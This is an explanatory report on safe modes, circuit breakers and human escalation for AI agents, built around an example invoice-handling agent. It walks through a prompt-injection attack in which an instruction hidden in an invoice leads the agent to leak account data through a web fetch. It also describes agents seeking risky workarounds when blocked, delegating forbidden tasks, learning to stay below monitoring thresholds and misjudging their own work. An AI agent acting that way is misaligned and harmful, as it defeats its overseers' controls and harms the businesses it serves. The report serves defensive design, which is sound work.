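Comparing agents with their neighbours worked better than using a fixed minimum score. With the fixed minimum, the breaker isolated all four healthy agents with one pair of models and none of them with another. With the comparison, it isolated both degraded agents and no healthy ones with either pair. A fixed threshold that works for one model can therefore be badly wrong for the next, which matters to any operator who changes models every few months.

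With two agents degraded, MeshHeal answered 83.9% of questions correctly and used 51,000 tokens per task. Symphony, which makes several plans in parallel and takes a vote, scored 80.7% with 115,000 tokens. When the agents got worse and recovered at different times, the two methods scored almost the same, at 81.2% and 80.6%. MeshHeal's clearest advantage over voting is therefore that it uses fewer tokens. Reviewing every output still takes many more tokens than doing no review, and a method with one managing agent used only 15,000. That method's accuracy fell to 42%, but its manager was one of the degraded agents.

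The degraded agents were also easy to spot. In an audit, reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded agents 0.08, a far wider gap than a typical model update would produce. MeshHeal also caught a milder downgrade, to a 4-billion-parameter model. But comparing agents with their neighbours can't reveal a problem that affects all of them equally, such as a provider's change that worsens the model they share. The tests also measured only whether answers were correct, so an agent that competently issues unauthorised refunds might still get excellent scores.

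### A breaker for a whole population

Agents can also cause trouble as a group while each stays within its own limits, so a breaker on each agent would not trip. For example, thousands of purchasing agents reacting to the same price change could swamp a supplier even if each places only a few orders.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a breaker for this case. They think very capable AI may first emerge from networks of less capable agents that trade and share work, and they want those networks to run as controlled markets. Borrowing from financial markets, they suggest monitoring the whole population of agents for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

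The breaker responds in stages. It might start by charging certain agents more for each transaction or limiting how often they can call a service. At the most severe stage, it pauses all non-essential activity across the system. Any halt automatically triggers an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified it and, if necessary, contained it. A breaker on a tool can safely reopen on a timer, but this one can't, because someone first has to find out why thousands of agents suddenly changed their behaviour.

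A false trip that pauses the whole system could also stop thousands of unrelated jobs, whereas one on a single tool removes one function for perhaps 30 seconds. The gradual stages help, but somebody still has to decide in advance which activity is essential. Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds. They intend the proposal for large future networks and say that designers still need to build and test such markets, starting with narrow uses.

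Stopping an agent may not stop its work, because an agent can delegate tasks to others in the network. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every process an agent starts or delegates. They also want to hide the details of the monitoring from agents, so that an agent can't learn to stay just below the threshold.

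## What can an agent still do with a safe-mode set of tools?

A circuit breaker blocks one tool or one agent, and a safe mode determines which of the remaining tools an agent can still use while something is wrong. The best-known safe modes are on spacecraft, where engineers have relied on them for decades.

### Safe mode on a spacecraft

When a spacecraft's onboard software detects a fault that it can't correct, it typically switches off the scientific instruments and abandons the planned work. It keeps the power, heating and radio running, turns any solar panels towards the Sun, and waits for instructions. Engineers on the ground then work out what happened and restore normal operation, which can take days. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before its only pass by Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. It switched to its backup computer, contacted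 Earth, and resumed scientific work on July 7.

Much of how safe mode works on spacecraft also applies to AI agents. Before launch, while they have time to test it, engineers decide what will stay on in safe mode, and people decide when safe mode ends. The spacecraft must also keep doing some things in safe mode, since a solar-powered probe that didn't turn towards the Sun would run out of power.

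A spacecraft's safe mode is an imperfect comparison for an agent's. A spacecraft in safe mode runs on simple, thoroughly tested code, but an agent in safe mode usually still runs on the same language model as before, and that model may be what went wrong. Unlike a spacecraft's sensor readings, the invoices an agent reads can contain instructions from strangers. A spacecraft also has a team listening for its signal, while a small company might take a whole weekend to notice that its agent has stopped paying suppliers.

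Entering safe mode can itself be dangerous. A spacecraft that stops its engine halfway through entering orbit can lose the mission, so engineers often set the software to carry on through faults during those minutes. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can also do harm, though on a smaller scale.

### Four questions about each tool

An operator can choose a safe-mode subset by asking four questions about each tool. Does it change anything? Can someone undo the change? Does it send data out of the organisation? Does it bring in text that an outsider could have written? The table lists the answers for an agent that uses eight tools to handle a company's supplier invoices.

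| Tool | Changes anything? | Can someone undo it? | Sends data out? | Brings in outsiders' text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | No | – | No | Yes |
| Read supplier record | No | – | No | Rarely |
| Search email | No | – | No | Yes |
| Fetch web page | No | – | Yes, in the address it requests | Yes |
| Draft email | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Send email | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change bank details | Yes | Only until the next payment | No | No |
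| Release payment | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No |

Some of these answers depend on timing. Anyone with access can restore a supplier's old bank details in seconds, but that won't recover money already paid to the new account. A draft email is harmless until someone sends it, and a busy colleague may do so without reading it closely.

A tool's description can also be wrong. A tool described as only reading invoices might also mark each one as processed, which could start a payment elsewhere. Sharma and Shah (2026) acknowledge this problem in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, which proposes a general architecture for running agents. Its rules classify an action as consequential based on the side effects declared in the tool's description, so something else has to catch the undeclared ones. An operator should therefore check what a tool actually does before including it in a safe-mode subset.

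### Why "read-only" is not enough

A safe mode that leaves the invoice agent only the four tools that change nothing would stop it from paying anyone, but the agent could still leak confidential records.

The danger comes from instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The US standards institute NIST calls the result agent hijacking and says many agents are vulnerable to it. In an example from *CounterSteer* (2026), a user asks for a summary of their email, and one message contains an instruction meant for the agent. The agent has only used a reading tool, but the attacker's text is now in its context alongside the user's request.

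Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, in white text on a white background. The instruction is to verify the supplier by opening a web page, with the supplier's account number and last three payments added to the end of the address. The agent looks up the supplier record, builds the address and fetches the page. The attacker owns the website, so the server's log now contains the account number and the payments. All three tools the agent used count as read-only, and removing "send email" would not have prevented the leak.

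Tools that are fairly harmless separately can be risky together. An agent can fetch web pages with little risk if it has no confidential information, or read supplier records with little risk if it can't send anything out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Toxic Combinations* describes a case with no hacker involved, in which restricted information about a business deal moved from a secure store to a public-facing system within minutes because an agent had both access to the data and freedom to act.

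In safe mode, the invoice agent should lose "fetch web page" while it can read company records. If it needs the web, the operator could limit the tool to a short list of fixed addresses that the model can't add anything to, or do the web research in a separate session that has no access to company records.

Safe mode has to start in a new session, because removing a tool doesn't remove what the model has already read. An agent that loses "read supplier record" halfway through a job may still have 50 account numbers in its context, and perhaps the attacker's instruction too. *LivePI* (2026), which tests agents against hidden instructions, notes that checks on tool calls act only after the model has read the text and reasoned about it, so its defence also scans text for suspicious instructions before the model sees it. Starting a new session removes both the records and the instruction, but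 it also loses the agent's progress, so an operator who suspects hijacking would do better to resume from a checkpoint made before the suspicious text arrived.

### From 256 subsets to a few profiles

Each tool can be on or off, so eight tools give 2^8 = 256 possible subsets. Twenty tools would give more than a million.

A simple rule eliminates most of the possible tool subsets. Suppose the operator doubts the agent's judgement or its information, and so switches off "send email", "change bank details" and "release payment". The five remaining tools have 2^5 = 32 subsets. Excluding the 14 that combine "fetch web page" with invoices, supplier records or email leaves 18.

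Software could apply this rule instantly, but it couldn't predict how the agent will behave with each of the 18 subsets. Some are useless, such as the one with no tools at all. With others, the agent might waste turns looking for a missing tool or guess at missing information. Finding out takes testing, which is better done before an incident. The operator can choose a few subsets in advance, test them, and name each one. These named subsets are usually called profiles, and the invoice agent might have four.

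| Profile | Tools | When the operator would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments down | Everything except "release payment" | The bank's system is unavailable, but nothing suggests a problem with the agent |
| Prepare only | Read invoice, read supplier record, search email, draft email | The agent has made unexplained payments |
| Records only | Read supplier record, draft email | Someone may have hidden instructions in invoices or email |
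| Public research | Fetch web page, draft email | A new session needs the web but no company records |

The profiles differ so much because whether a tool is safe depends on the fault. There is no reason to stop the agent from emailing suppliers that their money will be late during a simple outage, but after unexplained payments, a fraudster could learn from the same email that the money is on its way. The "payments down" profile also keeps the risky combination of web pages and confidential records, which the operator already accepts in normal operation, presumably with other safeguards in place.

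Another approach is to choose the tools separately for each job. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) includes a defence called Tool Filter in its comparisons. Tool Filter uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to choose which tools the agent can call. It does this before the agent acts, so instructions hidden in web pages or email that the agent reads later can't influence the choice. But if the request is to pay this month's invoices, the filter will presumably select "release payment", even when payments are the problem. An operator could use both methods and allow only the tools that are in both the job's selection and the current profile.

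### Taking a tool away

The weakest way to apply a profile is to tell the model about it. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes an elaborate version, SkillSonar, which is a set of instructions that an agent loads like any other skill. Before a sensitive operation, SkillSonar prompts the agent to check whether the action is part of its task. The agent then goes ahead, narrows the action or asks the user to confirm it. SkillSonar is easy to install, and the same instructions work in two agent products, Claude Code and OpenClaw. But it has no sandbox or outside monitor behind it, so it depends on the judgement of the agent it is supposed to restrain.

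Removing a tool's description from the prompt works somewhat better, because the model usually stops calling a tool that isn't listed. However, earlier calls to the tool may still be in the conversation, and the model can imitate them. If the harness runs any call it recognises, an imitated payment call will still go through.

The harness can prevent this by refusing the call. *LEANGUARD* (2026), for example, checks every tool call against a formal version of the operator's policy, and proves mathematically that the checking procedure applies those rules correctly. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent carried out no call that the rules forbade. According to the paper, the proof doesn't cover mistakes in turning the written policy into formal rules. It also assumes that the checker gets accurate information about the environment, and that every call with consequences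 passes through the checker.

That last assumption is the most worrying. Amazon sells a control of this kind, AgentCore Policy, which allows or denies agents' actions from outside their code. Agents can't bypass it, according to IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a report of a vendor's announcement. But the report also says the control applies to "selected agent actions", so the claim can only be true of those.

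A tool that runs commands on a computer makes it especially hard to catch every action. NVIDIA notes that many harnesses provide one because it handles a wide range of tasks without a separate tool for each. If the invoice agent had one, and the bank's password was stored on the same machine, the agent could contact the bank without using "release payment". A safe-mode subset that includes such a tool can therefore allow many actions even if it contains few tools.

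*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) enforces the limits at a lower level by intercepting system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file or connect to a network. Stored rules decide whether to allow routine calls, and a language model judges whether the others are necessary and safe for the current task. In tests with software engineering agents, this cut the success rate of attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%, while only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed. It added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each harmless task. The remaining success rate is still too high for an agent that can reach a bank account.

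Revoking the agent's credential at the bank is stronger because the bank then rejects the request whichever route the agent takes, even if the harness has a bug. But revocation can take time to reach every system, particularly when an agent is working offline. Sharma and Shah therefore recommend short-lived permissions for high-risk actions, along with a live check at the moment of use. If a permission expires after five minutes and the revocation message never arrives, the agent can continue for five minutes at most.

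Revocation also requires the agent to have its own credential. If it shares a login with the accounts department, revoking that login also stops the department from paying invoices. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to give each agent workload a separate identity so that they can limit or revoke its access individually.

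These methods work best together. For "release payment", the operator would revoke the credential to stop payments, refuse the call in the harness to block any attempts in the minutes before the revocation takes effect, and remove the description so that the model doesn't waste turns on a tool it can't use. For "draft email", a refusal in the harness is probably enough.

### Keeping a tool but narrowing it

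Sometimes the agent needs a tool that changes things. Nowaczyk names two reduced modes for the agent that looks after vehicles, monitor-only and derate-only, but doesn't list the tools in each. Judging by the names, the agent could only watch the vehicle in the first mode, and could also reduce its power in the second. Derate-only would suit the overheating vehicle much better, since monitoring alone wouldn't cool its battery. Nowaczyk makes such a mode safer by having any tool that acts on the vehicle accept only reversible changes within a cap.

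The invoice agent could have a similar tool that pays at most $500, and only to accounts that haven't changed for a year. Payments are harder to reverse than a power setting, so limiting the damage would depend more on the cap. Somebody would have to build and test this tool before the incident.

A limit on where an action goes can be more useful than a limit on its size. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) observe in *SPILLWAY* that genuine destinations usually arrive in a labelled field, such as the sender of an email or the account on a payment record, while hidden instructions arrive as free text. When an agent tries to send something to a destination the user didn't name, their check blocks the call unless the destination appears in a labelled field from a read-only tool or a fixed rule permits it. In their tests, a standard form of hidden instruction never redirected an action to the attacker,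 and an attacker that improved its attacks through reinforcement learning succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

With this check, the invoice agent could keep "send email" for replies to known suppliers. The check would protect payments less well if someone had already tampered with the supplier records, because it couldn't distinguish a fraudster's account number from a supplier's if it was in the right field. This is a good reason to remove "change bank details" even when "release payment" has a check on it.

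### Two published designs

Sharma and Shah's Agent Operating System has several degraded profiles. Simple local rules can take over when a remote model is unavailable, the agent can run with fewer capabilities during an incident, and a person can review its work when confidence drops. The behavior depends on the job. A customer-support assistant might give a limited answer, while a safety-critical controller might halt. If the component that enforces the rules is unreachable, agents must not treat a missing response as permission to proceed.

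The design also deals with a loophole in safe mode, which is that an agent without a tool might ask another agent to use it. Sharma and Shah require that whatever an agent passes on stays within what it has itself:

Perm(child) ⊆ Perm(parent)

Perm(parent) is the delegating agent's set of permissions, and Perm(child) is the set that the other agent receives for the task. The same applies to budgets and time limits, and several delegated tasks together can't exceed the parent's remaining budget. An invoice agent in "prepare only" therefore couldn't delegate a payment to anyone. If another agent needed broader permission, it would have to come from an independent authority. The operator would also need to withdraw permissions that the invoice agent had passed on before entering safe mode.

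All of this is a proposal. Sharma and Shah say they have not tested it on a large scale, and they leave much of the detail to later specifications.

A solar telescope in eastern China provides a more concrete example. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe a group of agents that check the sky for clouds, look for solar flares, judge the quality of the images and decide what to observe next. The system has four levels:

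- At level 0, the agents work normally with a remote language model.
- At level 1, the network is down. The agents that watch the sky and the data stop using a language model and produce plain data summaries in under 100 milliseconds. A smaller model at the telescope is supposed to take over the decisions.
- At level 2, the local model has failed too, and the telescope's older rule-based system takes control.
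- At level 3, a person operates the telescope.

A monitor checks whether the remote model responds. After three failures in a row, each with a five-second timeout, the system drops to level 1. This takes less than a minute and doesn't require a restart, and the system logs every switch. One successful call returns it to level 0, so an unreliable connection could make it switch back and forth.

The most reassuring part of this design is level 2, which relies on the telescope's earlier control software. That software ran for two and a half years before the agents were added, a longer record than most emergency procedures have. Level 1 is much less certain, because Tong and colleagues have not yet benchmarked the local model on dedicated hardware at the site.

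The telescope also checks commands at every level. The control software rejects commands that break its physical rules, each subsystem checks its own limits, and electrical cut-offs and mechanical stops protect the equipment if everything else fails. These checks should prevent damage, though a permitted command could still waste an hour of good weather. With this protection, the agents can keep all their tools even in a degraded mode. The invoice agent has no equivalent physical protection for the bank account.

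### A weaker model instead of fewer tools

Level 1 of the telescope's system is a different kind of degradation: the agent keeps its tools but switches to another model. This makes sense when the model's provider is down, because an agent without a working model can't use even a smaller set of tools.

The weaker replacement model will probably make more mistakes with the same powers. A sensible fallback would be much closer in ability to the original than the tiny model in Chen and colleagues' tests, but the operator still has to measure the difference on the actual job. The operator must also retest any profile that was tested with the stronger model, because the weaker one might, for example, be easier to fool with a hidden instruction. For the invoice agent, the cautious choice is to change the model and the profile together, so that the weaker model can prepare payments but not release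 them.

A system can also be designed to keep working without its language model. *SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for traffic lights. A language model turns a written instruction, such as one about an approaching ambulance, into a set of priorities. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, uses those priorities, queue lengths and waiting times to choose the signals. If the language model fails, the controller can keep changing the lights. The paper reports that the system was robust to component failures in simulations of four junctions in Kolkata.

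But calling a fallback like this one "robust" can hide what the system can no longer do. Without the language model, SIGMA can't interpret a new instruction about an ambulance. Ambulances are a small share of traffic, so the average waiting time might barely change while theirs gets much worse. A useful test would report ambulance waiting times separately from the average. Similarly, the invoice agent might process 95% of invoices as usual in safe mode but miss the one supplier who will stop deliveries tomorrow if the money doesn't arrive.

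### Will the agent improvise?

A serious objection to safe mode is that an agent with fewer tools may use the remaining ones in riskier ways. David Cottingham of the security company Airlock Digital argues in Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) that agents "don't simply stop when an action is blocked" but look for alternatives, however risky. Airlock Digital has an interest in this claim because it sells a product that addresses the problem, but there is independent evidence that agents look for alternatives. Iannillo and colleagues' agents often switched to another tool when one failed, though those tools were broken rather than forbidden, and switching was often reasonable.

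The harm an agent can still do depends on what its remaining tools can do together. Suppose the operator removes only "release payment", and the company also makes automatic payments every Friday. An agent trying to pay a certain account could change a supplier's bank details to that account, and the Friday run would send the money there. Under a "prepare only" profile, the worst it could do is write a persuasive draft asking a colleague to make the payment. Before approving a profile, the operator should therefore check for routes like these, including any automatic process that uses data the agent can change.

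A system can also offer the agent a safe alternative when it blocks a dangerous action. ETN, a Finnish electronics news site, reports on experiments by the security company Check Point that compared this approach with blocking alone. Adding the alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. ETN gives no figures and notes that this was a research experiment, not a test of a commercial product. Check Point promotes this approach, which it calls agentic steering, and sells security controls for agents, so the result needs independent support.

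In *Environment Steering* (2026), Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, track how data moves through an agent's tools and check it against the operator's rules. When the agent breaks a rule, it receives feedback that fits the situation and points it towards a safe alternative. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence. In LEANGUARD's tests, the model also corrected forbidden calls more often when the refusal identified the unmet requirement.

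The 0% figure deserves some caution. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) warns that a low success rate for fixed attacks does not prove robustness. It cites research in which attackers adapted their methods to eight defences and succeeded more than half the time.

Steering also assumes that the agent is still trying to do its job. According to ETN, Check Point recommends stopping an agent immediately and automatically if an attacker has taken control of it. Check Point recommends steering for what it considers the far more common problem, an agent that is too determined to finish its task.

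Steering needs a limit as well, or the agent could keep proposing slightly different forbidden calls. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), checks return specific feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter, and the agent can try again up to a fixed number of times. After that, the harness blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback. The invoice agent might receive a refusal stating that payments are unavailable, with instructions to add the invoice to a queue for the accounts team and move on to the next one.

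### Telling people about the reduced mode

An agent in safe mode can produce work that looks normal. The invoice agent usually checks a new supplier's website before it recommends a payment. It can't do this in "prepare only", but its draft may read the same, and the colleague who approves it will assume the check took place.

Sharma and Shah therefore require the system to record a degraded mode and to prevent anyone from mistaking it for normal operation. The telescope's log of every switch meets the first requirement, but a log mainly helps people who investigate afterwards. The colleague with the draft needs to know now what is missing, so a label such as "Prepared without checking the supplier's website" is more useful than "limited mode".

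The harness should add this notice, because the model may leave it out. The notice should also stay attached to the work when it goes to other agents. In Santos's experiments, agents treated the records they received as facts, and an unlabeled draft recommendation could easily become a confirmed payment two steps later.

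## When should an agent hand a decision to a person, and what if no one answers?

In "prepare only" mode, a colleague has to approve each of the invoice agent's payments. This works only if the colleague is available, understands the draft and has the authority to reject it. In Senior Executive's *How to Prevent Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (2026), the consultant Markus Kopko calls the escalation path "the weakest control in agentic architectures", because companies assume such a person exists but don't arrange for one.

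### The parts of an escalation protocol

An escalation protocol has six parts, and the operator has to fill in all of them before the agent starts work.

| Part | What the operator decides | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which actions or events go to a person | Any large payment, or any payment to a changed account |
| Recipient | Who decides, and who stands in for them | The accounts manager, then the finance director |
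| Information | What the recipient sees | The invoice, the account, and any check the agent skipped |
| Deadline | How long the agent waits | Two working hours for each person |
| Default | What happens if nobody answers in time | Hold this payment and prepare the others |
| Return | How the task goes back to the agent | Approval of this exact payment, valid until the end of the day |

Limits on cost or conversation length can trigger a handoff, just as risky actions can. The tianpan.co blog post *The Agent Degraded-Mode Spec Is the Document You Didn't Write* describes customer-service agents at Cox Automotive that have both limits. When a conversation reaches either one, a person at the car dealership takes over.

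The recipient needs the authority to stop the work, since someone who can only forward the request just adds delay. Kopko also recommends a target response time and a rehearsed recovery process.

It is easy to neglect how control returns to the agent after a person steps in. If the accounts manager approves a $5,000 payment and the agent then changes the account number, the approval shouldn't carry over. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties each approval to the exact action the person reviewed. If the manager pays the invoice herself, she has to record the payment, or the agent may resume from its checkpoint and pay again.

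### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, q the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and C the cost of the review and the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With one, it is (1 − q)·p·L + C, because some errors get past the reviewer. The agent should therefore escalate when

q·p·L > C.

Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, and a review costs $6, which is four minutes of someone's time at $90 an hour. For a $5,000 payment, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $80, so the agent should escalate. For a $100 payment, it prevents a loss of $1.60, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even payment is $375.

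Reviewers also reject good payments. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, they rejected 8% to 14% of legitimate requests, depending on what they saw. If reviewers reject 10% of good payments and each mistake costs $20 to sort out, a review costs about $2 more on average and the break-even point rises to about $500.

The rule also treats each action separately, although an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, note that earlier expected-utility models, such as Eric Horvitz's, cover only single decisions. Their model schedules checks throughout a long task to minimise the total expected time, including the time to find and correct an error and redo later steps. In a test with 48 participants, intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred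 them.

Some losses, such as a leak of confidential records, are hard to measure in dollars. A fixed rule is more practical for these, such as requiring a person to approve anything the agent can't undo. People already seem to think this way. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that permission decisions depend on an action's scope and risk, and that users care whether they can undo it.

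### When the agent misjudges its own work

The operator might let the agent estimate p for each action, since the agent has the most information about what it has just done. But if the agent estimates a 0.1% chance of error when the real chance is 2%, a review of the $5,000 payment is worth $4 under the rule, and the payment goes out unchecked.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured the size of such errors. They ran three models on 100 difficult programming tasks, then had another agent using the same model inspect each solution and estimate the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its solutions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, with 22% correct, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 61%, with 27% correct.

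An operator can correct a consistent bias by comparing past estimates with actual results, but estimates that don't distinguish good work from bad are much harder to fix. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the correct one would have the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that relied on these estimates would escalate almost at random.

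Estimates during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell as the task went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed solutions given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, though, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. The sample was small, and all three models are now about a year old.

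*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies a similar expected-utility rule to a model that can pass a task to a stronger model. In its mathematical analysis, the benefit also depends on how well the model's estimates match its actual chance of success. Most of the paper's tests are simulations.

It is safer to estimate p from records of how often each type of action has gone wrong, and to have the harness trigger escalations based on facts such as the amount or the age of the bank account. The agent should still be able to ask for help when it is unsure, but it shouldn't be able to cancel an escalation by saying it is confident.

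### Do agents ask at the right moments?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that they need help. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps, which the researchers created by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. One database task requires counting "quick pit stops" without saying what counts as quick. The agent can question a simulated colleague, which supplies the missing information only if the question is about one of the gaps. The researchers designed the tasks so that an agent can't pass without filling every gap.

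The table shows the results for three of the four models they tested. Each model had three attempts at a task.

| Model and type of task | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
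| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The fall in tasks solved makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because missing one gap is enough to fail. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each gap will ask about all four in a typical database task only 14% of the time. The last two columns are a better measure of asking. Trinh and colleagues combine the two columns into a harmonic mean called Ask-F1, so that an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that found 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions would score only 14.5%.

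The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of what the researchers call its alignment failures, Claude wrote that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A harness could escalate to a person when it detects a statement like that.

Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding each question that addressed a gap and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped it with programming.

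As of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, at 27.67%. Opus 4.6 scored 24.33%, but the margins of error are about five points, so the difference could be chance. More capable models have come out since.

Evidence from real use is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In a separate sample of Claude's stops, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches and only 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and Claude itself classified the data.

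This is weak evidence for an operator whose agent handles money. HiL-Bench tests whether an agent asks for missing information, and Anthropic counts how often Claude asks. Neither shows whether an agent would ask a person before making a payment that would go wrong.

### How carefully do people check?

The decision rule is reliable only if its value for q is accurate, and several studies suggest that reviewers often catch far fewer than 80% of errors.

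According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate isn't alarming by itself. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company also replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

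With q at 13.6%, the break-even point for reviewing a payment rises from $375 to about $2,200. At 5% it is $6,000, so even the $5,000 payment isn't worth reviewing. These figures may be too pessimistic for a finance team, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative to the prompts.

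*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, also found that many approve actions without looking closely. 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often did this, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

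*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough. For instance, it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

Approval fatigue is only part of the problem, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Some of these approvals are understandable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.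 Excluding that action, they still approved 32%, and some let the agent read private messages or permanently delete a timesheet.

In another group, a model approved eight of the actions automatically and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users still approved 46% of the seven, so seeing fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. A third group could set standing rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. Yan didn't assign everyone in this group at random, so comparisons with it are less reliable. Eighteen actions are probably too few to tire anyone out, and people may instead have approved whatever looked useful.

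Some people supervise by watching the agent and interrupting it instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, which rises to more than 40% after 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. That may work for code, which a developer can often restore, but it works less well for a refund, which can go out before anyone stops it.

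### What the reviewer needs to see

In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

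The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
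| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

According to the summary of the consequence, the attachment contains raw invoice data and the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The summary comes from a separate monitor that tracks each file's origin, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Its gain over the full log could be chance, since the adjusted reduction is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The difference between a short description and the summary is much larger, roughly corresponding to raising q from 45% to 76%.

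The summary helped less when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the summary. The monitor also has to find the problem first, and in a separate test it detected 89.2% of violations.

In a useful request, the invoice agent would tell the person that the payment goes to an account someone changed yesterday, and that it hasn't checked the supplier's website. If the agent only asks "Approve payment to Acme Ltd?", the person doesn't get the facts they need to decide.

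### How many reviewers it takes

The number of reviewers an operator needs, if they never have a spare minute, is

(agents × escalations per hour × minutes per review) ÷ 60.

If 200 agents each escalate three decisions an hour and each review takes four minutes, the work requires 200 × 3 × 4 ÷ 60 = 40 reviewers, or one for every five agents. At $90 an hour each, the reviewers cost $3,600 an hour.

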